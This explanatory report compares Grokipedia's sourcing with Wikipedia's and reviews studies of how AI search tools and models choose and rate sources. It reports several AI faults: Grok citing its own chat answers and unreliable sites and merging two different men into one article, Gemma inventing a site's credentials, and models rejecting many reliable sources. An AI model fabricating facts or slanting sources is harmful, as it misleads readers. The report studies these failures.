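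Grokipedia cited generally reliable sources slightly more often than Wikipedia did, and generally unreliable ones almost four times as often. For every 100 citations on Wikipedia, Grokipedia had almost 200. About 15 of these went to generally reliable sources, compared with roughly 13 on Wikipedia, and about 11 went to generally unreliable sources, compared with 3 on Wikipedia. Reliable sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations because its total was so much larger, so the citation shares can also mislead by making it look as if Grok dropped good sources.

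Article length matters most for the audit's figures on controversial topics. Among 2,056 articles in Wikipedia's category of controversial subjects, 85.5% of Grokipedia's versions cited at least one generally unreliable source, and 21.7% cited at least one blacklisted source. But if 5.4% of citations are unreliable, which is Grokipedia's overall rate, an article with 35 citations has an 86% chance of including at least one unreliable source, and a long article on a disputed subject probably has many more than 35. These percentages alone therefore can't show that Grok cites worse sources on controversial subjects than on others.

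### Is Wikipedia's list a fair yardstick?

Musk's supporters could object that scoring Grokipedia by Wikipedia editors' list of sources assumes the editors were right. xAI built Grokipedia because Musk thinks Wikipedia trusts the wrong people, so it is unsurprising that Grok cites sources those editors reject.

Wikipedia's figure for blacklisted sources is low, at 0.6%, partly because its spam filter blocks new links to them.

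Triedman and Mantzarlis also used scores that Lin, Lasser and colleagues made by combining several sets of expert ratings of news sites. These scores run from 0 to 1 and don't come from Wikipedia's editors. Sites scoring 0.6 or more received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or less received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations (12,522), but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. Among articles on controversial topics, 6.4% of Grokipedia's cited at least one of these low-scoring sites, compared with 1.9% of Wikipedia's.

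Grokipedia gave a smaller share of its citations to good sources than Wikipedia did by both measures. The share was 39% lower by Wikipedia's ratings and 22% lower by the experts' scores. Some of the difference between these figures could reflect the preferences of Wikipedia's editors, although the two sets of ratings also cover different websites.

Many of the sources that Wikipedia avoids are mediocre rather than terrible. The audit found 1,071 scored websites that Grokipedia cited and Wikipedia cited at most once, and their average score was 0.48. They include Swarajya, a right-wing Indian magazine with 6,369 citations, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, with 2,903. An encyclopedia could reasonably cite Swarajya on what the Indian right believes. I'm more doubtful that it should take facts about Chinese policy from the Global Times, but the audit didn't check which claims the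 websites supported.

The experts may share the outlook of Wikipedia's editors, but Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its leading critics, rejects it. He has argued that The Epoch Times, which Wikipedia deprecates, should count as a reliable source, as DiResta notes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Yet when he reviewed Grokipedia's first version, he traced several inaccuracies to bad sources. In *Grokipedia*, he blames a lack of the human judgment needed to question a source, particularly when it conflicts with others.

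Some of the citations are also hard to defend by any standard. At launch, the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited a conversation on X in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of it was speculative. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to shared Grok conversations like this one. Conservative and liberal editors might disagree about Fox News, but neither would accept a chatbot's answer as evidence for an encyclopedia that the same chatbot is writing.

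InfoWars is a less clear-cut case. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* points out that the site's owner, Alex Jones, owes $1.4 billion to families of the Sandy Hook school shooting's victims for repeatedly calling the massacre a hoax. Grokipedia cited InfoWars 34 times at launch. Two of the citations were in its article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that blames Bill and Hillary Clinton for a series of deaths. They supported statements about what InfoWars had published, which is a legitimate use of a bad source. But the Grokipedia article also described such lists of deaths as "drawing on public records and witness accounts", and did not warn readers about the site's record.

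### Do the news sources lean right?

In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) examined the political leaning of cited news outlets, which is a separate question from their reliability. They started from the 20,000 most-edited articles on the English Wikipedia and downloaded 17,790 usable pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles between November 5 and 11, 2025. For each article, they averaged the scores of the news outlets it linked to, using an existing dataset that rates many outlets from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

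For example, an article with three links to an outlet rated −0.4 and one link to an outlet rated 0.6 scores −0.15. If Grok replaces one of the three links with a second link to the right-leaning outlet, the score becomes 0.1, a shift of 0.25 to the right.

Some pairs were near copies, and in the rest Grok had substantially rewritten the article. The rewritten articles cited outlets that leaned systematically further right than Wikipedia's, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion. In a later version of the study, published in the journal PNAS in 2026, the affected topics include religion, history, and literature and art (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, *Epistemic Substitution*, 2026).

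A shift to the right isn't an error in itself. Yang and Colavizza found that the news outlets Wikipedia cites lean moderately liberal, so the shift could bring some articles closer to the middle, which is roughly what Musk promised. The shift would be a fault if the new outlets got more facts wrong, but leaning scores don't measure accuracy. The scores also rate whole outlets by American ideas of left and right, which may not suit an article on Indian history.

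Yasseri and Mohammadi also found that Grokipedia has fewer references per thousand words than Wikipedia, 20.8 against 35.0. This is compatible with the launch audit, in which Grokipedia had about twice as many citations, because Wikipedia's most-edited articles have hundreds of footnotes, while many of its ordinary articles are short and have few.

### Fewer scholars, more websites

The most recent large audit of Grokipedia's citations uses data from September 2026. Mehdizadeh and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from Wikipedia's most-revised articles and used the language model Gemini Flash 3.6 to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type.

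| Type of source, September 2026 | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate and commercial | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Charities, campaign groups and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
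| Posts, forums and other user-generated content | 1.4% | 6.6% |

The sorting was imperfect. A second model agreed with the first on 81.8% of a test sample, and where the models disagreed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Sorting errors could therefore explain the small difference in opinion pieces, but the gap in academic sources is much too large for that. The gap also appeared in a second sample of 200 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, where academic sources made up 61.8% of Wikipedia's citations and 35.8% of Grokipedia's.

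The launch audit seems to show the opposite, with 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. The results probably differ because the studies classified sources differently. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified the website that a link leads to, so a historian's book on Google Books counted as a Google page, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in their sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and editors cite other books without a link.

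Grokipedia may cite less scholarship than Wikipedia because an agent that works through web searches depends on what is online, while a volunteer can also use printed books. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the gap should be widest in fields whose best work is in books. In articles on history and society, scholarship made up 14% of citations in the average Grokipedia article and 36% in Wikipedia's. In science and technology, where researchers publish mostly in journals, the figures were 25% and 35%.

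The types don't form a ranking. For San Francisco, the two encyclopedias cited almost the same mix of types, which seems harmless. The Holocaust was among the subjects where the mixes differed most, and readers have more reason to worry about sourcing there because the subject has both a huge scholarly literature and many publications promoting denial.

### Do the launch figures still hold?

Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025 with the same articles in September 2026. The share of citations to academic sources rose only slightly, from 9.9% to 10.4%, while the share to news fell by 3.6 percentage points and the share to reference works rose by 2.5. Some articles had also begun to cite Grokipedia itself, a practice Wikipedia bans for its own articles. In the larger September sample, 29 of the 1,000 articles, including those on Iran and Israel, did this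 a total of 269 times.

These figures cover types of source, so they don't show whether Grok still cites as many blacklisted websites. The old percentage of articles citing them may no longer hold. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found that 1,394 articles on members of government shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in Grokipedia's first version to 6,500 in its second. A shorter article is less likely to include a bad source, even if Grok is no more careful. However, the typical article among the 69 hardly changed in length. Another reason for doubt is that the launch audit covers less than 15% of Grokipedia's current articles, and the launch articles were mostly on popular subjects.

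### Slanted wording

A writer can slant an article without changing its sources. In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law banning most abortions after a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", though the same footnote could support both sentences.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the political slant of Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians. They used a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a sentence's author is to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, but only 53% of 590 Democrats. In November, they expanded the sample to 1,614 politicians and compared the wording with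 congressional voting records, which were available for 1,022. The more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

The most liberal politicians' biographies moved left and the most conservative ones' moved right, as if Grok wrote about each politician in the voice of their supporters. Biographies of Republicans whose races received money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra shift. The main weakness is that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. For example, DeWine does oppose abortion, and the classifier may rate an article that dwells on a politician's positions as partisan even when it's fair.

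Vlahos and colleagues asked four language models to rate the neutrality of articles on politicians from many countries. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. The exact percentages mean little because they depend so much on which model is judging. DeepSeek, for example, called 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The models' agreement on the ranking is more informative. Despite their different standards, all four found Grokipedia less neutral on average, including Grok, which found the smallest difference.

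### Two Bill Adairs

Grokipedia can also make errors about a person when every source is reliable. As described earlier, it gave the journalist Bill Adair the career of a baseball player with the same name. The article lists the player's 20 home runs for the Montgomery Rebels alongside the journalist's Pulitzer Prize. It also states that managing the Chicago White Sox in 1970 "highlighted" his "readiness for higher-level responsibilities".

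No list of reliable sources could prevent this mistake, which is treating pages about two different men as if they were about one. The baseball database and the university's website may both be accurate. Checking dates would have caught the mistake, since someone who had played 19 minor league seasons before managing in 1970 would now be over ninety, and Adair still teaches at Duke University.

Adair counted 32 errors in a separate Grokipedia article that really is about him. Grok seemed to have made up only seven of them, such as an award from Manhattan College. The article has 5,600 words, so it averages one error every 175 words. Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and no errors, whereas at Grokipedia's rate it would have four. Few people are better placed than Adair to check these details, but this is only one person's entry.

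Still, Adair thinks that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article on him dwells on trivial events, neglects bigger ones and contains no criticism of his work. He argues that Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and can add context and balance that Wikipedia lacks. An audit that only counts bad sources would miss this benefit. The benefit is a reason to let a model search widely, but a much weaker reason to publish what it finds without checking it.

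### How does Grok choose?

xAI hasn't published enough about Grokipedia's search tools, instructions or rules for selecting sources for outsiders to explain these patterns. Grok may prefer think tanks and forums, or its search engine may rank them highly, or xAI may have told it to rely less on the press. Any of these could produce the same footnotes.

Grok spreads its citations evenly. It averaged 20.8 references per thousand words across the 17,790 articles from November 2025, 21.8 across the 1,000 from September 2026, and 20.5 across the 200 important ones. In both September samples, the rate varied far less from article to article than Wikipedia's did. Mehdizadeh and colleagues think this is consistent with Grok adding citations at a fixed rate whatever the subject, but they can't confirm it.

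A quota would matter for reliability. On Wikipedia, a cluster of footnotes often marks a disputed passage, because challenged statements need a source. Under a quota, the number of footnotes would depend only on the passage's length. Grok would also have to cite something even where its search had found nothing good, which might explain some of the Reddit threads. To check this, researchers would need the pages Grok found but didn't cite, as well as the ones it cited.

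## Which sources do AI search tools and research agents favour?

Researchers know more about how AI search tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity choose their sources than about how Grok does. These tools search the web and write a short answer with citations. Researchers have compared the citations with ordinary search results, and in one experiment they swapped the web addresses on search results without changing the text.

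### What the tools cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their public websites. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites. ChatGPT gave an average of 14.7 sources per answer, and the other three gave seven or eight.

The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, while more than half of the sites received only one. Four types of site stand out among the top 25:

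| Type of site | Share of the top 25's citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 33.0% | 7.9% |
| Wikipedia | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Academic and scientific | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| Social media, including Reddit and YouTube | 8.8% | 2.1% |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 23.8%. Its figures are minimums, except for Wikipedia's, because smaller government sites and journals outside the top 25 would add to them. News outlets barely appear in the top 25, but the tools could still cite news often, because hundreds of newspapers cover American politics and the citations could be spread across them.

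Counting types of site also doesn't show whether the pages were right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that follows a claim from the citation to the passage and then to the reliability of the source.

In the largest test of how AI assistants handle news sources, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) to grade more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* explains that these are missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. For example, an assistant that quotes the BBC but credits Reuters has a sourcing problem, even though both are good sources.

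There is less evidence about deep research agents. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) describes a small test in which Google's and OpenAI's agents surveyed academic research on language processing. Both tended to cite Facebook and Reddit links, and both relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original studies. Wikipedia's editors would object less to the reliance on surveys and summaries than to the social media links, because a survey paper is often the better source on the state of a field. However, an author who reports the result of a particular experiment should read the original study.

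Any list of the sources AI tools favour dates quickly. Marketing companies track AI citations for clients who want to be cited, and their figures are more recent than academic ones, though less transparent. Southern reported in October that government health, research and regulator sites had risen in ChatGPT's American citation rankings, while sites that publish explainers had fallen (*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, 2026). The same month, Constantin reported that ChatGPT cites news more than Gemini or Google's AI search features do (*'AI is now a decision layer for customers'*, 2026). In November, Goodwin reported that Google AI was citing social media 52% more and ChatGPT 44% less (*Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, 2026).

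### Compared with ordinary search

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources that ordinary Google Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its results, returned for 11,500 queries in December 2025. The overlap between two lists of sources, measured as the number of pages on both divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.18 for AI Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 for Gemini and AI Overviews. Each system returned about nine pages, so a score of 0.18 means that roughly three of the nine were the same.

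Chance explains only a little of this. When the researchers repeated a query, the similarity between the two sets of results was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Gemini's score means that about a third of its pages changed between searches. An AI author built this way could write the same article twice from noticeably different sources.

A low overlap with Google isn't a fault in itself. On a measure that gives more weight to the top results, Google agreed even less with Bing than with either AI system, and few people would consider Bing's results worthless.

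Ordinary search was more likely to return popular websites and the sites of government or educational institutions, while the AI systems returned more content from Google's own sites, especially YouTube. The first source listed came from one of the world's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. The finding about government sites is compatible with the many government citations that Allaham and Diakopoulos found, since a tool can cite government sites often and still do so less often than ordinary search would.

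Popular sources aren't necessarily reliable, so Grossman and colleagues also looked up credibility ratings for the sources returned in searches about members of Congress and their election opponents. The raters considered 10.6% of ordinary search's sources questionable, 11.4% of AI Overviews' and 15.0% of Gemini's. Only about half of the sources had a rating, so the difference between ordinary search and AI Overviews may mean nothing. Gemini also relied more on Grokipedia and on Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans.

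AI search tools also reach pages that hardly any human searcher would see. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than 60% of the links in AI Overviews appeared in Google's top 100 ordinary results. That could help an encyclopedia, because the Tarnbridge census table might well rank 114th. But the tool also loses whatever protection Google's ranking gave against poor pages.

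### What the search offered and what the model chose

Some of these differences arise because a model cannot access certain sites. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, among them the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that Gemini never cited, though ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep Gemini from using their content. Gemini had no access to Nature's pages, so the missing citations are not evidence that it rates the journal as unreliable.

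*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) separates the model's selection of sources from the search engine's by comparing the pages the search returned with those the answer cited. In real use, agents cited only 1.7% to 34.0% of the returned pages, depending on the platform. The cited pages came from more popular sites than the search results as a whole.

At first this seems to contradict the finding that AI tools cite less popular sites than Google does. But a search tool may give the model less popular pages than Google's first page would contain, and the model may then pick the best known of them. (The study describes popular sites as more "authoritative", but its ranking measures popularity, and Facebook outranks almost every national statistics office.)

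Even these comparisons are incomplete, because a model may read a page without citing it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed citations as a full record of what a system retrieved. Results can also depend on how researchers reach the model. Many audits use an API, the connection that companies provide for other people's programs. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a comparison in which the API matched ChatGPT's cited sites more often than its exact pages. An audit through the API may therefore be a fairly good guide to which websites ChatGPT cites but a poor guide to which pages.

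A model might pick better-known sites because their pages answer the question better or because the search engine listed them first. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions an earlier test in which agents favoured evidence that they saw early or repeatedly. Testing whether a site's name has its own effect requires comparing equally suitable pages in the same position in the search results.

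### A test with equally suitable results

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, did this with 12 models and 4,822 requests (1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers). The model wrote a search query and received up to ten live results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. It could then select any number of them as suitable, but it couldn't open the pages.

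To identify equally suitable results, the researchers first broke each request into requirements. For instance, a request for papers on training language models to follow visual instructions has two requirements, the training and the visual instructions. A separate model then judged which requirements each result met, without seeing web addresses or site names. Its judgments matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators' judgments matched each other. Two results from different sites counted as a match if they met exactly the same requirements.

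To remove the effect of position, Song and colleagues showed each list repeatedly, moving every result along by one place each time, until each result had appeared once in every position. A list of ten results was therefore shown ten times. They could then check, for example, whether a model selected an arXiv paper in third place and whether it selected a matching blog post in the same place.

Each comparison ends with the model selecting only one of the two results, or treating both alike. A win rate would overstate the model's preference for a site that mostly faced unpopular opponents, so the researchers estimated a rating for each site that takes its opponents into account, as chess ratings do. They then used the ratings to calculate a *preference score*, the predicted gap, in percentage points, between how often the model selects a site's results and how often it selects equally suitable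 ones from an average site. Suppose that in 100 comparisons with an average site, a model selects only the first site's result 30 times, only the average site's result 10 times, and treats them alike 60 times. The first site's score is then +20.

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. These are some of the scores for academic papers:

| Site | Average score | Range across the 12 models |
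|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing | +30 | +16 to +47 |
| arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review | +26 | +16 to +34 |
| US National Institutes of Health | +12 | +2 to +21 |
| ScienceDirect, a journal publisher's site | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| ResearchGate, where researchers share their papers | 0 | −11 to +19 |
| Medium, a blogging site | −16 | −26 to −5 |
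| Reddit | −28 | −38 to −21 |

Most academics would find this order sensible, but every model scored arXiv above ScienceDirect, even though peer reviewers have checked most research papers on ScienceDirect and may not have checked those on arXiv. The requests probably explain this, since the published examples concern machine learning, where researchers post nearly everything on arXiv. The same preference would be dangerous in an article about a drug.

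The models differed on Emergent Mind, a site that summarises research papers. Six preferred it and three avoided it. An AI encyclopedia could therefore start citing such summaries more often, or stop citing them, just because its owner changed models.

### When the less suitable result won

Song and colleagues then compared pairs of results that differed by a single requirement, counting only the cases in which the model selected only one of the two. When the less suitable result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the model selected the less suitable one 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When both sites were neutral, it did so 19% of the time, which gives a rough baseline for how often models make this mistake when the site's name doesn't influence them.

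For academic papers, the 68% figure ranges from 48% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 70% for Qwen3.5-27B. In every domain, when the other site was neutral, most models were more likely to pass over a better result from an avoided site than to pick a worse one from a preferred site. An AI author that avoided sites in this way would miss sources such as a specialist's careful blog post.

These percentages don't yet prove that the site's name causes the preference. Papers on arXiv may have clearer titles or fuller snippets than blog posts, which the list of requirements wouldn't capture. This would raise arXiv's preference score and help its less suitable papers win.

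### Hiding and swapping the names

So Song and colleagues showed the models the same lists with the web addresses removed and any site name in the text replaced by "the website", and the preferences weakened. When the researchers restored the names and addresses, the scores of preferred sites rose by an average of 5.8 points and those of avoided sites fell by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models in this test, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

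They also took pairs of equally suitable results, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the addresses. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to choose one result each time. If addresses made no difference, it would choose the result with the preferred site's address half the time. It chose that result between 54% and 61% of the time for academic papers, depending on the model, and between 60% and 82% of the time for products.

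This is strong evidence that the name matters, because the text and the positions were the same under both labels. The effect is much smaller for papers than for products. The model can learn a lot from a paper's title and abstract about whether the paper fits the request, while a product snippet often leaves out something the buyer asked for.

### Two possible causes

A model could learn the preference in training. If products from one shop usually fit the request better, a model rewarded for choosing well can learn to look for the shop's name instead of comparing the products. To test this, Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products that carried invented shop names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when two products were equally suitable. That fell to 25% to 29% when the shop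 had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs.

The experiment shows that training can create such a preference. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of existing models, so they couldn't show that it created the preferences in those models. The experiment also suggests that training can remove a preference. Before training, the three models favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, choosing it up to 63% of the time. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it about 50% of the time.

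Missing information may be another cause. One request was for a shirt under $50, and neither result gave a price. The model chose Walmart's shirt over eBay's because of "typical Walmart pricing". When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both results, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often. Tulu-3-8B's rate fell from 88% to 59%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96% to 94%, so the missing price explains very little of Qwen's preference.

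Song and colleagues also tried instructing the models. Telling them that a web address has no relation to the price changed almost nothing, but telling them that the avoided shop is usually cheap reduced the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points. The second instruction replaces one prejudice with another that may be false, and whoever writes it has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

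### When a familiar name is good evidence

A familiar name can be worth relying on when there is little else to go on. Suppose 70% of papers from a well-known conference meet a certain requirement, compared with 40% of blog posts, and neither source's snippet mentions it. The conference paper is then the better choice. But if the blog post's snippet shows that it meets the requirement, the blog post is better, because it almost certainly qualifies, while the conference paper has only a 70% chance. The models often chose the source with the familiar name even in cases like this.

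This reasoning assumes that the aim is to find a page that fits the request. An encyclopedia also needs the page to be correct, so the source's name deserves more weight there. For example, an agent might search for the liver effects of Tarvexin, the invented migraine drug that injures the liver in about one patient in 1,000, and get two results. In one snippet, the manufacturer states that no patients had liver injuries. The other snippet, from the systematic review, breaks off before any mention of the liver. By Song and colleagues' measure, the manufacturer's page is more suitable and choosing the review is a mistake, but a Wikipedia editor would readily choose the review.

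The editor would then read the review, though, which the agents in the experiment couldn't do. Using a name to decide what to open first does little harm if the agent then checks the page. It would be an error for the agent to cite the review just because it was a review if it contained nothing about the liver.

The same distinction affects which remedies suit an AI author. Opening the page, like adding the missing price, gives the model more information without requiring it to ignore anything useful. Training a model to ignore names is riskier. It makes sense for shirts, because the seller doesn't affect a shirt's colour, but a claim about liver injuries is more likely to be true in a systematic review than in a press release.

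The shopping and hotel results therefore show that a web address can sway a model's choice and that models from different companies often have similar preferences, but not how often an AI encyclopedia would choose the wrong source. The results for academic papers are closer to reference writing, but the models were choosing papers on a topic, not evidence for a sentence. Most of the 12 models were also small or inexpensive. More capable models might do better, but within the Qwen and Llama families the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones. Song and colleagues also didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so their scores can't show whether the preferred sites are more reliable.

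## How closely do models' ratings of sources match experts' ratings?

Researchers can also ask a model directly how reliable a source is and compare its answer with those of professional raters of news sites. If models' ratings were as good, an AI author could use them for the many sites that neither the professionals nor Wikipedia's editors have rated.

### The usual test

The February 2025 revision of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Yang and Menczer gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, one at a time. The model had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no information about the site. It was given only the address, so it had to rely on information from its training.

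The expert scores used for comparison come from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Triedman and Mantzarlis also applied these scores to Grokipedia. The raters include NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that review news sites. Other researchers have models compare outlets instead of scoring them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), for example, includes a prompt to rank two outlets by their journalistic standards. Both methods measure only the model's stated judgements, which may differ from how it acts when it has to choose between sources.

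Yang and Menczer measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. To calculate it, rank the sites once by the model's scores and once by the experts', and let *d* be the difference between a site's two ranks. With *n* sites and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1.

Suppose experts rank five newspapers A, B, C, D, E, and a model ranks them C, A, D, B, E. The differences in rank are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 10, and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. The model has put seven of the ten pairs in the same order as the experts. In a long list, a correlation of 0.5 typically means agreement on about two thirds of pairs, and 0.8 means agreement on about four fifths. Random ordering would average half. The measure ignores the level of the scores, so a model that rates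 every site too highly can still have a correlation of 1.

The nine models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings, ranging from 0.45 to 0.55. The models' average correlation with one another was 0.79, which is about how well NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check agree. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from the same descriptions of news outlets. If so, an AI author gains little by asking three models to rate a site, because their ratings aren't independent.

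### Sites the models don't know

Only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine models. Larger models declined to rate sites more often than smaller models from the same company, mostly when the sites were unpopular. This behaviour is desirable in an AI author, since a model that declines to rate an unfamiliar site can look it up instead.

Smaller models tended to answer anyway and make more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that five of the nine models had confused aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, with aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site. Grokipedia made the same kind of mistake when it treated two men called Bill Adair as one person.

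A model can also invent a site's credentials. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 about gooddaytemple.com, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having low credibility. Gemma described a charity for poor families in Temple City, California, with published annual reports and four stars from a charity-rating service, all of which it had made up. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave the site a low rating only because it knew nothing about it, but this would still count as a success in a correlation with the experts' ratings.

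### Do models judge as people do?

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news sites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

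Those rejections would matter more in practice than in the experiment, where about half of the sites were unreliable. Suppose an AI author's search returns pages from 1,000 sites, of which 900 are reliable. A model that catches 95% of the unreliable sites but also rejects 35% of the reliable ones would reject 95 unreliable sites and 315 reliable ones. More than three quarters of the rejected sites would be reliable, and many of them would probably be small or unusual publications, since the models did worst on borderline cases. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about three quarters of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated "medium".

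Loru and colleagues also compared how people and AI agents reached their verdicts. They had 50 volunteers judge Italian news sites in fixed steps: choose five of six criteria, rank them, read the homepage and up to two articles, and give a verdict. AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the direct comparison covered 27 sites. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents usually favoured openness about who owns the site, which the volunteers often ranked last. The volunteers gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

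Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace judgment with statistical approximation, which produces an illusion of knowledge. But the volunteers' verdicts barely matched NewsGuard's, so judging differently from the volunteers is hardly a fault. Professional fact-checkers also look up who owns a site. And the criteria a model picks from a list may not be the ones that determine its verdict.

A stronger test removed the homepage and showed the models only the web address. The results were scored with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The homepage hardly helped GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.79 with it and 0.77 without it. It helped Gemini 1.5 Flash more, with scores of 0.86 and 0.78. A model can evidently achieve most of its score from a site's name alone.

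### Have newer models improved?

At first sight, models' ratings match experts' closely. Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three freely downloadable models to rate 47 American and German news outlets. The models' ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones.

But the test was probably easier. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 on the American outlets, while its close relative Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.51 in Yang and Menczer's study. One update is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The 47 outlets were all well known enough for pollsters to ask the public about them, and the experts' ratings came from one organisation instead of several. It isn't clear which difference matters more, since Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity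 and how accurately the models rated it. Even with well-known outlets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b initially refused to give a rating in nearly 9% of queries.

Eldifrawi and colleagues gave a more recent model, GPT-5.5, a harder test by asking it to sort 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility, with 20 sites in each group. It got about 56% right, compared with 33% for guessing. On their full set of 300 sites, it also saw up to five articles from each site and got 59% right. These percentages aren't directly comparable with correlations, but they give no sign that the problem went away between 2024 and early 2026.

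### Giving the model a political identity

Yang and Menczer had data on the politics of the audience for 2,683 of their sites. For each site they subtracted the experts' rating from the model's, so a site rated 0.6 by experts and 0.4 by the model would score −0.2. Without any political instructions, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly more favorably, relative to the experts' ratings, than right-leaning ones.

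They then added a sentence telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. As Republicans, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites. As Democrats, all but one favoured left-leaning sites. As Independents, five showed no significant bias and the other four leaned slightly left. The Independent ratings were closer to the experts' than the default ratings were, and the average of the ratings from all three roles was about as close. Whoever writes the standing instructions for an AI encyclopedia could therefore shift its ratings of news sites with one sentence, perhaps without meaning to.

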